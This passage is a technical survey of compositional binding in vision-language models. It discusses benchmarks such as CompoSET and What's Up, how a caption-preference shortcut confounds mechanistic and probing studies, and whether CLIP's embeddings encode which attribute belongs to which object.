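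Wang and colleagues suggest that the edited images are easy because Stable Diffusion, which generated them, was trained on data similar to CLIP's. They add that images may differ more in their pixels than they appear to people. A simpler explanation is that many of the edits add or replace something recognizable, such as adding sunglasses or replacing a dog with a cat. The video frames have the opposite problem, since some are so dark or blurry that a model might fail without making any binding error.

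The graphics program gives more control over what changes between the images. On pairs made with it, CLIP scored 22.4% when the images differed in an attribute, 5.8% when they differed in the number of objects, and 0.75% when they differed in location. Even when both images come from the same scene, then, CLIP's score depends heavily on what the edit changes.

For *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) took their own photographs, moving household objects around in front of a camera on a tripod and keeping the lighting as constant as they could. Their What's Up dataset has 820 photos in 205 sets of four. In about half the sets, an object is on, under, to the left of or to the right of a piece of furniture. In the others, one object is in front of, behind, to the left of or to the right of another on a tabletop. The sets include unusual arrangements, such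 as a dog on a table, so guessing the most common arrangement doesn't help.

CLIP picked the right caption out of four for 31.0% of the photos. Guessing would give 25%, and people got 100% on a sample. Some models chose the same one or two prepositions for every photo. CLIP prefers "left of" to "right of", and it shows similar preferences in other pairs of opposites. Delisle and Perona found that CLIP was correct on 92.2% of the photos where the answer was "on" but only 22.3% of those where it was "under". For "in front of" and "behind", the figures were 80.4% and 10.8%.

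Particular words may cause some of this problem. Kamath and colleagues tested two versions of CLIP on captions that said which of two objects was behind the other. The models averaged 52%, about the same as guessing. When the captions put one object "in the background", the average rose to 67%. "Background" was about four times as common in the training captions as all the other spatial words they studied combined. A model can therefore fail a What's Up item even if its image vector records where the objects are.

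### One edit at a time

CompoSET, by Delisle and Perona, applies the same-scene approach to more complicated images and more kinds of change. It has 1,776 edits of 80 scenes, about 22 per scene, and the edits fall into 16 types. Most change one thing, such as an object's color, material, position or state, and four types swap something between two objects or people.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 described each scene and proposed the edits. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew the scene, then redrew it with instructions to make one change and leave everything else alone. Sonnet also wrote captions at three lengths. The shortest might be just "a red metal tin" and "a blue metal tin", while the longest also describe the surrounding scene.

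One of the two authors reviewed every edit and rejected 511 of 2,287, usually because the edit changed something else or didn't match its caption. They also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check 300 pairs for unintended changes, and confirmed two of the changes it flagged. The resulting error rate of 0.67% is a minimum, because they didn't review the pairs Gemini didn't flag.

On average, 8.3% of the pixels differ noticeably between the two images in a CompoSET pair, compared with about 97% in Winoground, BiVLC and ColorSwap. What's Up had already reached 11%, though with only two objects per photo. Pixel counts exaggerate some differences, since moving the camera slightly can change almost every pixel without changing the scene. The cosine similarity between CLIP's image vectors gives a better idea of how close the pairs are. It averages 0.986 between a CompoSET image and its edited version, compared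 with 0.609 between two unrelated CompoSET scenes.

All 22 dual encoders scored below the 16.7% expected from guessing. The best, SigLIP-2 SO400M, got 13.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 12.4% to 15.5% that allows for many edits sharing a scene. These are the group scores of five of the models on CompoSET and four earlier datasets, all measured by Delisle and Perona:

| Model | CompoSET | Winoground | What's Up | ColorSwap | BiVLC |
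|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 4.4% | 7.5% | 2.2% | 8.7% | 47.2% |
| NegCLIP | 7.0% | 8.0% | 4.1% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| SigLIP-2 L/16 | 13.6% | 14.0% | 2.3% | 44.3% | 52.8% |
| SigLIP-2 SO400M | 13.9% | 15.2% | 4.2% | 39.7% | 49.5% |
| DreamLIP | 13.7% | 11.5% | 5.4% | 61.0% | 53.9% |

Delisle and Perona conclude that training on swapped captions doesn't help when the images change too. They compare NegCLIP with a version of CLIP that scored 7.8%, but NegCLIP started from a different version, CLIP ViT-B/32, and scored 2.6 points higher than that one. Fine-tuning without swapped captions might have produced the same gain.

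### Changing one color or exchanging two

CompoSET's overall score is a poor measure of binding, because only 350 of the 1,776 edits are exchanges. Models also did very badly on some of the other edits. Of the 14 models with published results for each edit type, none scored above 2.3% when an object became transparent or opaque, or above 3.2% when its state changed, for example from open to closed. These failures lower the overall score even if they come from poor recognition rather than poor binding.

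Comparing two types of edit within the dataset is more informative. In one, a single object changes color, so a red tin might become blue. In the other, two objects swap colors, so a red tin and a blue bottle become a blue tin and a red bottle. The table gives group scores for both types, and for the same two types of edit applied to materials.

| Model | One color changed | Two colors exchanged | One material changed | Two materials exchanged |
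|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 20.4% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| NegCLIP | 30.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| SigLIP-2 L/16 | 38.5% | 2.6% | 14.7% | 1.3% |
| SigLIP-2 SO400M | 36.2% | 3.5% | 13.7% | 2.6% |
| DreamLIP | 52.4% | 18.6% | 12.2% | 3.0% |

The 22 models scored from 17.2% to 52.4% when one color was changed, but 21 of them scored 5.8% or less when two colors were exchanged.

A model can often match the red and blue tins to their captions by detecting which colors are present, but this doesn't work for an exchange, because both images contain the same colors. Both tests use the same scenes, image generator and kind of attribute. Small objects or an unfamiliar image style should lower both scores, so the large gap between them is good evidence of a specific difficulty with binding. The comparison is less useful for materials, because most models could barely match images to captions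 even when only one material changed.

The color comparison still has two weaknesses. The edits come from the same scenes but don't necessarily involve the same objects, so the exchanges may involve smaller or less noticeable objects. A tighter test would change the tin alone, then the bottle alone, and count the exchange only if the model passes both. Strong preferences could also hide some binding information, so it would help to know how often *g* is positive for each type of edit.

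DreamLIP is the exception on colors. It learned from 30 million images with detailed captions generated by another model, and its training matched each image to several short pieces of its caption. It scored 18.6% on exchanged colors, which is about chance but more than three times the next-best score. Together with its 61.0% on ColorSwap, this suggests that DreamLIP represents some information about which object has which color. It scored only 3.0% on exchanged materials and 0.3% on exchanged positions, so the advantage may not extend beyond color.

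DreamLIP's training also seems to help with longer captions. Its score rose from 13.1% with the shortest captions to 13.7% with the longest, while SigLIP-2 SO400M's fell from 14.6% to 12.4%.

### Was the earlier progress an artifact?

Delisle and Perona argue that recent progress by dual encoders is probably an artifact of how earlier datasets were designed. Their main evidence is that the same models score much higher on datasets whose paired images come from different scenes.

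For BiVLC, the type of edit explains most of the difference. Only 359 of its 2,933 items are swaps. Miranda and colleagues report that CLIP scored 57.3% on replacements and 13.7% on swaps. CLIP fails the swaps even though the images come from unrelated scenes. CLIP's high total shows that it can recognize a replaced element, which is a different ability from binding.

On Winoground and What's Up, all 22 models were below chance, so there was little apparent success to explain away.

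ColorSwap is the best case for the artifact claim, because every item is a swap and scores still rose a lot. SigLIP-2 L/16 got 44.3% there but only 2.6% on CompoSET's exchanged colors. An unrelated background can't produce this by itself, but a clue connected to the captions might. If the umbrella is much larger than the dress, one image is mostly yellow and the other mostly white, and a model could match the main color to the color the caption mentions first. Such a clue could arise unintentionally, but the published scores don't show whether models use it.

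The other possibility is that the differences between CompoSET's paired images are harder to see. An object detector found an average of 20.7 objects per scene in CompoSET, compared with 5.1 in Winoground and 6.1 in BiVLC. The median edit changes less than 5% of the pixels, which is an area equal to two or three of the 49 patches into which CLIP ViT-B/32 divides an image. A model that binds colors correctly for two large objects might still fail on small ones, such as a tin and a bottle on a crowded cart.

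Scores for prompted models show that many of the items are solvable, but not how many. On 200 items, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a text score of 71.5%, an image score of 47.0% and a group score of 42.5%. Sonnet also wrote CompoSET's captions, which may have helped it, although it wrote both captions in each pair. Newer models may well do better.

These models make four separate choices instead of producing four scores, so their chance level is 6.25% rather than the usual 16.7%. Burapacheep and colleagues use the same 6.25% for prompted models on ColorSwap. The 12% to 13% that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored is therefore probably better than guessing.

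CompoSET has no human score to show how much of the remaining difficulty comes from unclear images. It also has no measure of how often two people would agree that an edit was visible and correct, because it had only one reviewer. Because a single generator produced every image, some of the failures may be specific to its style or the way it makes edits.

A direct test of the artifact claim would keep CompoSET's captions and add a second version of each item, in which the generator renders the edited caption as a new scene. If unrelated scenes inflated the earlier scores, models should do much better on the new version. The edited objects would have to be about the same size in both versions to keep perception equally difficult.

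## What can a mechanistic claim rest on when the captions give the answer away?

A mechanistic study of a caption pair usually starts from a score difference. The model scores the true caption higher than the false one, and the researcher looks for the component responsible. If the item has only one image *I*₀, the difference is

*s*(*I*₀, *C*₀) − *s*(*I*₀, *C*₁) = (*a*₀ − *a*₁) + 2*g*

The first part is the caption preference, and only the second depends on which caption goes with which image. Suppose the difference is 0.10, made up of 0.08 from caption preference and 0.02 from 2*g*. The researcher runs the model on the false caption, copies in one component's state from the run on the true caption, and finds that this restores 80% of the difference. The component could do this just by raising the score of plausible sentences, without doing any binding, so the result doesn't show that the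 model uses it to work out that the horse is eating the grass.

This argument and its applications to particular methods below are inferences from the scoring formulas, not published results. Existing studies support parts of the argument.

### Measuring a component under both images

The remedy is to repeat the patch with the image that matches the other caption. In the example, the first caption leads by 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10 with its own image and by 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06 with the other one, where it is false. If a patch raises the first caption's lead by *E*₀ with image *I*₀ and by *E*₁ with image *I*₁, then

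- its effect on the caption preference is (*E*₀ + *E*₁)/2
- its effect on 2*g* is (*E*₀ − *E*₁)/2

Here are three made-up components:

| Component | Effect with *I*₀ | Effect with *I*₁ | Share of the 0.10 difference restored | Share of the interaction restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.08 | 80% | 0% |
| B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 50% | 50% |
| C | 0.02 | −0.02 | 20% | 100% |

A study that used one image would rank component A first and component C last. Ranking the components by their effect on the interaction term reverses the order.

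For a dual encoder, the second image adds almost no work. If the image vectors **u** and caption vectors **v** all have length 1, then

*g* = (**u**₀ − **u**₁) · (**v**₀ − **v**₁) / 4

A patch inside the text encoder changes only the caption vectors, so the researcher can compare the patched vectors with both images without running the text encoder again. The formula also shows that moving the two caption vectors further apart raises *g* only if they move apart in the direction in which the two image vectors differ.

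A binding claim requires an effect on *g*, but that effect doesn't prove binding. A head that detects horses may also affect *g*, because a model can't tell what the horse is doing if it can't find the horse. If the false caption replaces a word instead of swapping two, *g* may measure only recognition. The size of the effect depends on whether the researcher uses probabilities or log-odds.

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, used a similar split to study accuracy. They score every text with every image, then use the averages to approximate the model as closely as possible with the sum of a text score and an image score. Any accuracy lost in the approximation must have come from the interaction between text and image. With this approximation, LXMERT's accuracy on VQA 2.0, a set of questions about photos, fell from 70.3% to 40.5%, compared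 with 23.4% for always giving the most common answer. On seven tasks not balanced to require both inputs, removing the interaction often reduced performance little or not at all, even when the original model had beaten a simpler one.

Their averaging suggests a partial substitute for the second image that datasets like ARO lack. A researcher could estimate a model's preference between two captions by scoring both with many other photos. But most of those photos won't show a horse or grass, and the preference may differ in photos that do.

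### What each kind of evidence can show

In the simplest case, a model is given one image and picks the true caption 85% of the time. That accuracy is evidence of binding only to the extent that a preference for certain captions can't explain it. BLIP scored almost as high on ARO's relations with a noise image as with the real one, so its accuracy there may be only weak evidence of binding.

Language models can pick most of ARO's true relation captions without the photos. A probe could therefore do well at distinguishing true captions from swapped ones by detecting how plausible each caption is, even if its input includes information from the image.

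A common probe for dual encoders is a linear model given the image and text features side by side. Hessel and Lee point out that such a model can only add a text score to an image score. When it chooses between two captions for the same photo, the image score is the same for both, so any success must come from the captions. A probe for binding needs to let the two vectors interact, for example by multiplying them, and it needs items in which each caption is true of one image and false of the other. All four image-caption pairs from an item should also be in the same split, either training or test.

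Ablation means disabling a component to see what the model loses, and a text shortcut can make the results misleading in both directions. If disabling a head lowers accuracy on ARO, the head may have been supplying the preference for plausible captions. If accuracy doesn't change, the head may still be essential for binding. In the example above, removing the whole interaction leaves a difference of 0.08, so the model still picks the true caption. Accuracy on such items could stay at 100% even after the researcher disables the only component that does any binding. Measuring the effect on *g* would reveal both mistakes.

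Researchers also look for features, which are patterns in a model's internal state that seem to stand for one thing, and label them by the inputs that activate them. Suppose a feature is active for "the horse is eating the grass" and inactive for "the grass is eating the horse". This isn't enough to call it a binding feature, because it could be responding to plausible sentences in general. A dual encoder's text encoder never receives the image, so its features can't indicate whether a caption is correct. At most, they can represent what the caption describes, such as that the horse is the one eating. A feature representing that should also be active for "the horse is eating the sofa" and inactive for "the cow is eating the grass". In a fusion or generative model, a feature for a correct match should be active when each caption is paired with its own image and inactive when the images are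 swapped.

### Success and failure are not equally affected

A text shortcut weakens conclusions from a model's success more than conclusions from its failure, so CLIP's low score on ARO's relation test is still informative.

Text shortcuts can make some negative results misleading. A strong preference for the wrong caption can hide a positive *g*, as CLIP's preference for "left of" may do. And although a finding that the model failed is fairly safe from text shortcuts, a finding that disabling a head did nothing is not, because a shortcut can make a real binding component look unimportant, as the ablation example shows.

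### An available shortcut may go unused

The argument so far shows what a component might be doing, but a model doesn't have to use a shortcut just because the dataset contains one. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) makes this point about natural language inference, a text task in which a model judges whether a second sentence follows from a first. Models that see only the second sentence do well on some of these datasets, which had led many researchers to dismiss the models that see both.

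They collected examples that a blind model or a bag-of-words model had solved, kept the second sentence, and rewrote the first, which gives the context, so that the correct answer changed. In one example, the second sentence, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", contradicts a first sentence about a lush green field. In the edited version, the first sentence has her crossing the Sahara, so the second follows. For most kinds of edit, the full model was right 75% to 78% of the time, so it was clearly using the context. But it was right only 42% of the time when the answer changed from "neutral" to "follows", so it still relied on the shortcut in some cases.

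Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated this kind of test by replacing one part of the input with the same part of a random example and counting how often the model's answer changed. A blind model's success was a poor guide to the full model's behavior. In reading comprehension, blind models did very well, yet the full models changed their answers more than 95% of the time when the passage was replaced. On MNLI, a language inference dataset, the full models changed their answers only 47% to 82% of the time.

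Elazar and colleagues also tested BLIP on VQA 2.0. It changed its answer 65.1% of the time when the photo changed and 89.6% of the time when the question changed. They describe the models as more attentive to images than to text, but these figures show the opposite. Some unchanged answers are legitimate, since "no" can be correct for both photos.

Replacing the image with a random photo is too easy a test of binding, because a model that ignores who is eating what will still change its output when the horse disappears from the picture. The replacement image has to contain the same things in the other arrangement.

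Models also differ in how much they rely on a shortcut for the same items. Wu and colleagues measured a linguistic gap that was large for NegCLIP and close to zero for BLIP's matching head. A patching result from NegCLIP therefore needs the correction more than one from BLIP, although some of the components BLIP uses may still have a caption preference despite the small gap in accuracy.

### Do answers from prior knowledge have their own machinery?

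Some studies show a model an image that conflicts with prior knowledge, such as a blue strawberry or a three-legged ostrich, and look for the components that determine whether it answers from the picture or from what is usually true. These studies provide some evidence that models have separate components for favoring the familiar answer, which would make the concern more serious.

When asked to count, models often give the usual number even when the image shows a different one. *CounterCount* (2026) tested 16 models on paired images and found that accuracy fell from 91.6% on ordinary images to 49.5% on altered ones. In most of the errors, the model gave the usual number.

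Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, studied colors in five generative models. They paired the same image of a blue strawberry with two questions, "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color is a strawberry usually?". By patching between the two runs, they identified 2.5% to 4.8% of the attention heads, mostly in the second half of the network. Disabling the heads that promoted the answer from the other run changed 68% to 96% of the answers based on prior knowledge, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of those based on the image. They conclude that models follow the image by default and that a small set of heads overrides it with prior knowledge.

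However, the two runs have different questions, so these heads may partly carry the instruction to ignore the picture. Lietzow and colleagues therefore repeated the search with a fixed question and two images. About 61% of the heads it selected had also been selected in the first search. Disabling the new promoting heads changed 1.8% to 40.6% of the image-based answers across the five models. They take this as support for the same conclusion because 40.6% is still well below 68%. But in three of the models, the new heads mattered more for image-based answers than for prior-based ones. In the smaller Qwen model, disabling them changed 40.6% of image-based answers and 1.4% of prior-based ones. The choice of runs to compare therefore strongly affects what the selected components appear to do.

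Lietzow and colleagues suggest pairing each of the two questions with each of the two images and looking for an effect beyond the sum of the separate effects of changing the question and changing the image. The interaction term for captions follows the same logic.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, also found late heads that push the answer toward prior knowledge and others that push it toward the image. In one example, a wolf howls at the sun and the model must complete "The wolf is howling at the". LLaVA-NeXT gave the usual kind of answer (such as "moon") 27% of the time. Strengthening 20 heads of the first kind and weakening 20 of the second raised this to 74%, and doing the reverse lowered it to 16%. The same change to 100 random heads had little effect. Weakening the heads that push toward the image did not change accuracy on ordinary questions about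 whether an object was present, so these heads seem to matter mainly when the image conflicts with prior knowledge.

Models seem to use a different mechanism when the prompt contains false information. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) asked three models to describe, for example, four waterlilies in a photo of three. The models repeated the false number 43% to 64% of the time. Disabling three to ten attention heads, many of them in the first layer or two, cut this to between 1% and 10%, while disabling random heads in the same layers made little difference. "The model relied on text" can therefore refer to at least two mechanisms, one that copies from the prompt and one that draws on stored knowledge.

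Some of the patching evidence is weaker than it looks. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed models an image of a blue banana and copied in the internal states from a run on a yellow one. Copying the states at every position changed 60% to 84% of the answers from the image's color to the usual one, and most of the effect came from the image positions. But the second image shows a yellow banana, so "yellow" could come from that image instead of from prior knowledge. Copying states from a run on a green banana would separate the two explanations. The study's stronger evidence comes from probes, which identified the altered color about equally well whether the model answered "blue" or "yellow".

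The closest precedent for patching the interaction term is the work of Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*. They used 197 pairs of images in which an edit changes the correct count, for example from two legs to three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was right on 138 of the original images but only six of the edited ones. For each pair, they measured how much the edit shifted the model from the usual count *A*₀ toward the new count *A*₁:

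[*s*(*I*₁, *A*₁) − *s*(*I*₁, *A*₀)] − [*s*(*I*₀, *A*₁) − *s*(*I*₀, *A*₀)] = 4*g*

A general preference for "two" cancels out because it is the same for both images. Copying the state at the last position of the prompt from the edited image's run into the original's produced a shift of 0.067 just before layer 27 and 0.223 just after it, out of a total of 0.301 at the output. Nearly all of the increase across layer 27 came from its attention step.

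This shows when information about the edit reaches the answer position, but not where the model first computes that information. At the layers Nooralahzadeh and colleagues chose, copying only the last position switched at most 1% of answers from the image's color to the usual color, while copying every position switched most of them. The edits also add or remove something, so here *g* measures sensitivity to a count, not binding.

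Generative models therefore probably have components that favor the familiar answer and are partly separate from those that carry information from the image. A patching study on ARO could find the components that favor the familiar answer and mistake them for binding components. Whether the same heads also favor plausible captions is unknown, because none of these studies used swapped captions or a dual encoder such as CLIP.

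### Checks before making a claim about binding

Most of these checks need no new data:

- Run several blind models on the exact items in the study. Udandarao and colleagues had one that scored 75.2% on SugarCrepe's object swaps, which an average over the whole dataset would hide. Keeping only the items that a model gets right can make the problem slightly worse. For NegCLIP on ARO's attribution test, it would raise the share that language models can solve from 84.5% to about 87%.
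- Exchange the images. If an item has no second image, use unrelated photos or noise. A component that has the same effect with every image is changing the caption preference.
- Train control probes on randomly flipped labels, as Diwan and colleagues did. This doesn't rule out a text shortcut, because flipping the labels destroys the shortcut too. A second control should keep the labels and replace the images.
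- Match the true and false captions in length and in the number of words between each attribute and its object. Otherwise a component that tracks length or nearness could appear to track binding. Patching also requires the same number of tokens if the positions are to line up.
- Choose components on one set of items and test them on another. LLaVA-NeXT has 1,024 attention heads, so about 51 would pass a test at the 5% level by chance.

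The study also needs enough items. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* items, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

SugarCrepe has 246 object swaps, so scores near 50% or 60% have a margin of error of about 6 points either way. With Winoground's 400 items, the margin is about 5 points. A margin of 3 points requires about 1,070 items, and a margin of 2 points requires about 2,400.

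To compare the same model before and after an ablation, researchers need to count how many answers change in each direction. Suppose that disabling a head changes 20 of the 246 answers from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 4.1 points, but the margin of error is 4.3 points, so the head may have no effect on accuracy. With small samples, even large differences can be uncertain. When Lietzow and colleagues repeated their ablation on 21 unusual scenes with LLaVA-NeXT, it changed 38.1% of the prior-based answers and 14.3% of the image-based ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

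Measuring effects on the interaction term may take even more items, because these effects can be much smaller than the score difference. If a patch changes 2*g* by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between items, the margin of error with 50 items is 0.028, which is too wide to rule out zero. With 246 items it is 0.012, which is narrow enough.

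## Do the embeddings hold binding information that matching scores miss?

For a dual encoder, the interaction term *g* is a quarter of the dot product of two differences, one between the image vectors and one between the caption vectors. It can be zero on the mug and grass item for three reasons. The image encoder may give both photos the same vector, the text encoder may give both captions the same vector, or both encoders may record the difference but in perpendicular directions. Suppose the image vectors differ by (0.2, 0) and the caption vectors by (0, 0.2). Each difference is easy to detect, but *g* is zero. Rotating the caption vectors a quarter turn clockwise raises *g* to 0.01.

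### Probing each encoder separately

In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained separate probes on CLIP's image and caption vectors. They used three sets of computer-generated two-object scenes, with captions such as "red cube and blue sphere". The CLEVR scenes contain cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colors. PUG:SPAR has 32 kinds of animal, but the animal on the left is always blue or grass-textured and the one on the right is always red or stone-textured. The researchers built PUG:SPARE, with 12 animals in eight colors, to remove this link between color and position.

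For each kind of object, one linear classifier was trained to predict its color from the image vector and another to predict it from the caption vector. The test scenes paired colored objects that hadn't appeared together in training. CLIP was also tested on choosing between the true caption and one with the colors swapped.

| Dataset | Image probe | Caption probe | CLIP choosing a caption | The same, after a linear map |
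|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 96% | 100% | 58% | 95% |
| PUG:SPAR | 99% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| PUG:SPARE | 95% | 100% | 50% | 94% |

The researchers compare the probes with random guessing among all the colors, which gives 12.5% on CLEVR and PUG:SPARE. That baseline is too low, because a probe could guess between the two colors in the scene even if the vector didn't record which object had which. Such guesses would be right 50% of the time on PUG:SPARE and about 56% on CLEVR, where both objects sometimes have the same color. CLIP's results are still far above these higher baselines.

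As a control, the researchers trained new encoders to list the colors in a CLEVR scene without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders scored 66% for images and 85% for captions. The caption score is too high for a true bag of words, so the text encoder must have kept binding information that its training didn't require.

In a follow-up, *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found that even encoders with random weights keep some binding information. Probes of the random encoders identified objects by their combined properties with 60% accuracy from captions and 71% from images, compared with 100% and 96% for CLIP. Some of what a probe finds may therefore be carried over from the input rather than learned in training.

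Plausibility can't explain these results, because the scenes pair colors and objects arbitrarily. Position could explain the PUG:SPAR image results, but not those from the other two datasets. The caption probes have a different weakness, because the color word always comes right before its noun.

With up to ten objects in a CLEVR scene, the caption probes stayed above 80%, while the image probes fell from about 90% to about 60%. In another test, a classifier had to detect whether an image of many green spheres and red cubes also contained a single red sphere. It was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, whereas CLIP did no better than guessing at choosing between captions. A classifier could solve this without binding, because a red sphere makes the number of red things one larger than the number of cubes. But CLIP would have to count very precisely for this to work in a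 crowded image.

### Aligning the two encoders

Koishigarina and colleagues then tried to align the binding information in the two encoders. Their method, LABCLIP, leaves CLIP unchanged and multiplies each caption vector by a trained matrix **A**:

*s*(*I*, *C*) = **u** · **Av**

They trained the matrix to score true captions above others, including swapped ones. As the table shows, this raised accuracy on the artificial scenes from near chance to between 94% and 97%. A general preference for some captions can't explain the gain, since a swapped caption for one scene is the true caption for another. The result is good evidence that both encoders record which object has which color, but that CLIP's score doesn't match the directions the image encoder uses for this with those the text encoder uses.

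The results on photos are weaker evidence. These are for CLIP ViT-B/32, with training on MS-COCO:

| Test | CLIP | LABCLIP without swapped captions | LABCLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, attribution | 63% | 64% | 69% | 71% |
| ARO, relations | 63% | 59% | 82% | 81% |
| ARO, word order (MS-COCO) | 48% | 32% | 81% | 86% |
| SugarCrepe, swaps | 62% | 69% | 74% | 75% |

LABCLIP's gains look much like NegCLIP's, and plausibility could explain them in the same way. If most image vectors share a common direction, LABCLIP's matrix can turn the vectors of plausible captions toward that direction and raise their scores with every image. LABCLIP did almost as well on the artificial scenes without swapped captions in training, but it needed them on ARO.

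The matrix also made CLIP worse at recognizing single objects. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 56% to 46% after training on MS-COCO, and to 51% after training on a set of web captions.

### Combinations missing from training

Lewis, Nayak and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022), using similar shapes. For an image of a red cube and a yellow sphere, CLIP had to pick "red cube" from five labels, which also included "red sphere", "yellow cube" and two random labels. On the held-out colored shapes, CLIP was right 92.4% of the time with one object in the image, but only 31.4% with two. A model that ruled out the random labels and guessed among the other three would score about 33%.

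Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the two-object training set to 86.9%, but accuracy on the held-out set fell to 0.25%, which is too low to be guessing. A preference for familiar labels could produce this result, because "red sphere" and "yellow cube" had been correct labels in training and "red cube" never had. The near-zero score therefore doesn't show that the vectors lack binding information.

Another of their tests has a similar problem. All the held-out scenes showed a cylinder in front of a cube, and CLIP got none of them right. Half its errors swapped the objects and half reversed the relation. Always choosing "cylinder behind cube" would produce this pattern. The colors and arrangements are arbitrary, so plausibility can't explain the results of either test, but a preference for certain labels can explain the lowest scores.

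LABCLIP scored 1.29% with the same held-out colored shapes. When Koishigarina and colleagues divided the data so that every colored shape appeared in training, it scored 94.3%. They argue that only this second test separates binding from generalization to new combinations. That is reasonable if the question is what CLIP's vectors contain, but LABCLIP may still have to learn each colored shape separately.

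Uselis and colleagues give a possible explanation. They trained small networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its objects' properties, then tested them on objects not used in training. The predicted vectors usually contained the right individual properties, but for images, probes identified the right objects less than 20% of the time. CLIP's vector for a red cube seems hard to predict from its vectors for other red things and other cubes.

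Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ABE-CLIP*, also criticize LABCLIP for doing poorly on new combinations. They attribute this to CLIP representing the whole image with a single vector, which they think blurs the details, so they match individual words to image patches instead.

### Does the text encoder lose the binding?

Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, measured how much of a caption can be recovered from its vector. They trained a language model, T5, to reconstruct web captions from their vectors, then tested it on 18,100 new captions, such as "an orange cat chasing a dog". On the main part of the test, T5 reconstructed 13.2% of captions exactly from CLIP ViT-B/32's vectors and 28.5% from ViT-L/14's. With vectors from an encoder trained for this purpose, T5 reached 92.9%, so a single vector can hold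 enough information to reconstruct most of these captions.

When T5 recovered the right words from CLIP's vectors for captions that tested matching attributes to objects, it put them in the wrong order 52% of the time for ViT-B/32 and 56% for ViT-L/14. That is about the rate one would expect if the vectors didn't record the order. Yet the caption probes scored 98% to 100% on the same two versions of CLIP.

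The two results are compatible because the tasks are different. Each probe was trained on captions in the same format as the test captions and only had to choose a color. T5 had to write a whole sentence, of a kind that may have been rare in its training captions. The probes show that the embeddings of simple captions contain the binding information, while T5's failure shows only that this decoder couldn't recover it reliably.

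Plausibility can't have raised T5's scores, because the captions combine nouns at random, as in "a crab lifting a rhino". But it may have lowered them because, as Kamath and colleagues acknowledge, T5 may write the more common arrangement of the words regardless of what the vector contains.

The paper also tested CLIP on 600 pairs of photos whose captions differed by one word. When T5 failed to reconstruct either caption, CLIP ViT-L/14 failed the text score 83% of the time, compared with 47% when T5 reconstructed both. The paper concludes that a recoverable caption is necessary but not sufficient for matching, but "necessary" is too strong because CLIP still passed 17% of the items with a failed reconstruction. Many of the captions also test recognition instead of binding, such as whether a fire hydrant is blue or white.

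*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) reports that, on altered captions, a probe for spatial relations did much worse with CLIP's text states than with word counts. This suggests that CLIP makes the relation word harder to read. But word counts can't represent which object is on the left, so the comparison provides little evidence about binding.

### Can one cosine space represent binding?

The 2025 paper *Is CLIP ideal?* argues that better training can't solve the problem. It sets four requirements for a space of length-1 image and caption vectors compared by cosine similarity: recognizing content, binding attributes, representing spatial relations and handling negation. According to the abstract, no such space can meet any two of these at once, but the proofs cover only the conflicts between recognizing content and each of the other three.

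The proof for binding has two steps:

1. An image of two objects should have a vector close to the vectors for both objects and far from those for all others. If the vectors for all the objects add up to roughly zero, the best choice is the sum of the two objects' vectors, scaled to length 1.
2. Giving object *x* the attribute *a* shifts its vector slightly toward the attribute's text vector: **i**(*x*ₐ) = (1 − δ)**i**(*x*) + *p***t**(*a*). The weight *p* is the same for both objects, because the proof assumes that the attribute is equally typical of each.

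Before scaling, a scene in which *x* has attribute *a* and *y* has attribute *b* then has the vector

(1 − δ)(**i**(*x*) + **i**(*y*)) + *p***t**(*a*) + *q***t**(*b*)

Exchanging the attributes gives exactly the same sum.

Delisle and Perona describe the result more cautiously, as holding "under CLIP-like assumptions". The crucial assumption is that redness shifts every object's vector in the same direction. The proof allows random noise in the shift, but not a consistent component specific to red cubes. Here is a made-up space that has one:

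| | Cube | Sphere | Red | Blue | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue sphere | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Blue cube | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Red sphere | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Red cube and blue sphere | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue cube and red sphere | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Each scene is still the sum of its objects, as in step 1. If captions use the same coordinates, the true caption has a cosine similarity of 1 with its image, and the swapped caption has a similarity of 9/11, or about 0.82. The word "cube" scores 0.60 with either scene, and a word for an absent object scores 0. This small space therefore represents both content and binding.

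CLIP seems to have a similar structure. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) found that the vector for a phrase is close to the sum of the vectors for its words. Uselis and colleagues found that separate properties explain up to 84% of the variation in CLIP's caption vectors, while whole objects explain up to 92%. When they subtracted the part explained by separate properties, probes could still identify objects 99% of the time from captions and 85% from images. Vectors can therefore contain binding information even when separate properties explain most of their variation.

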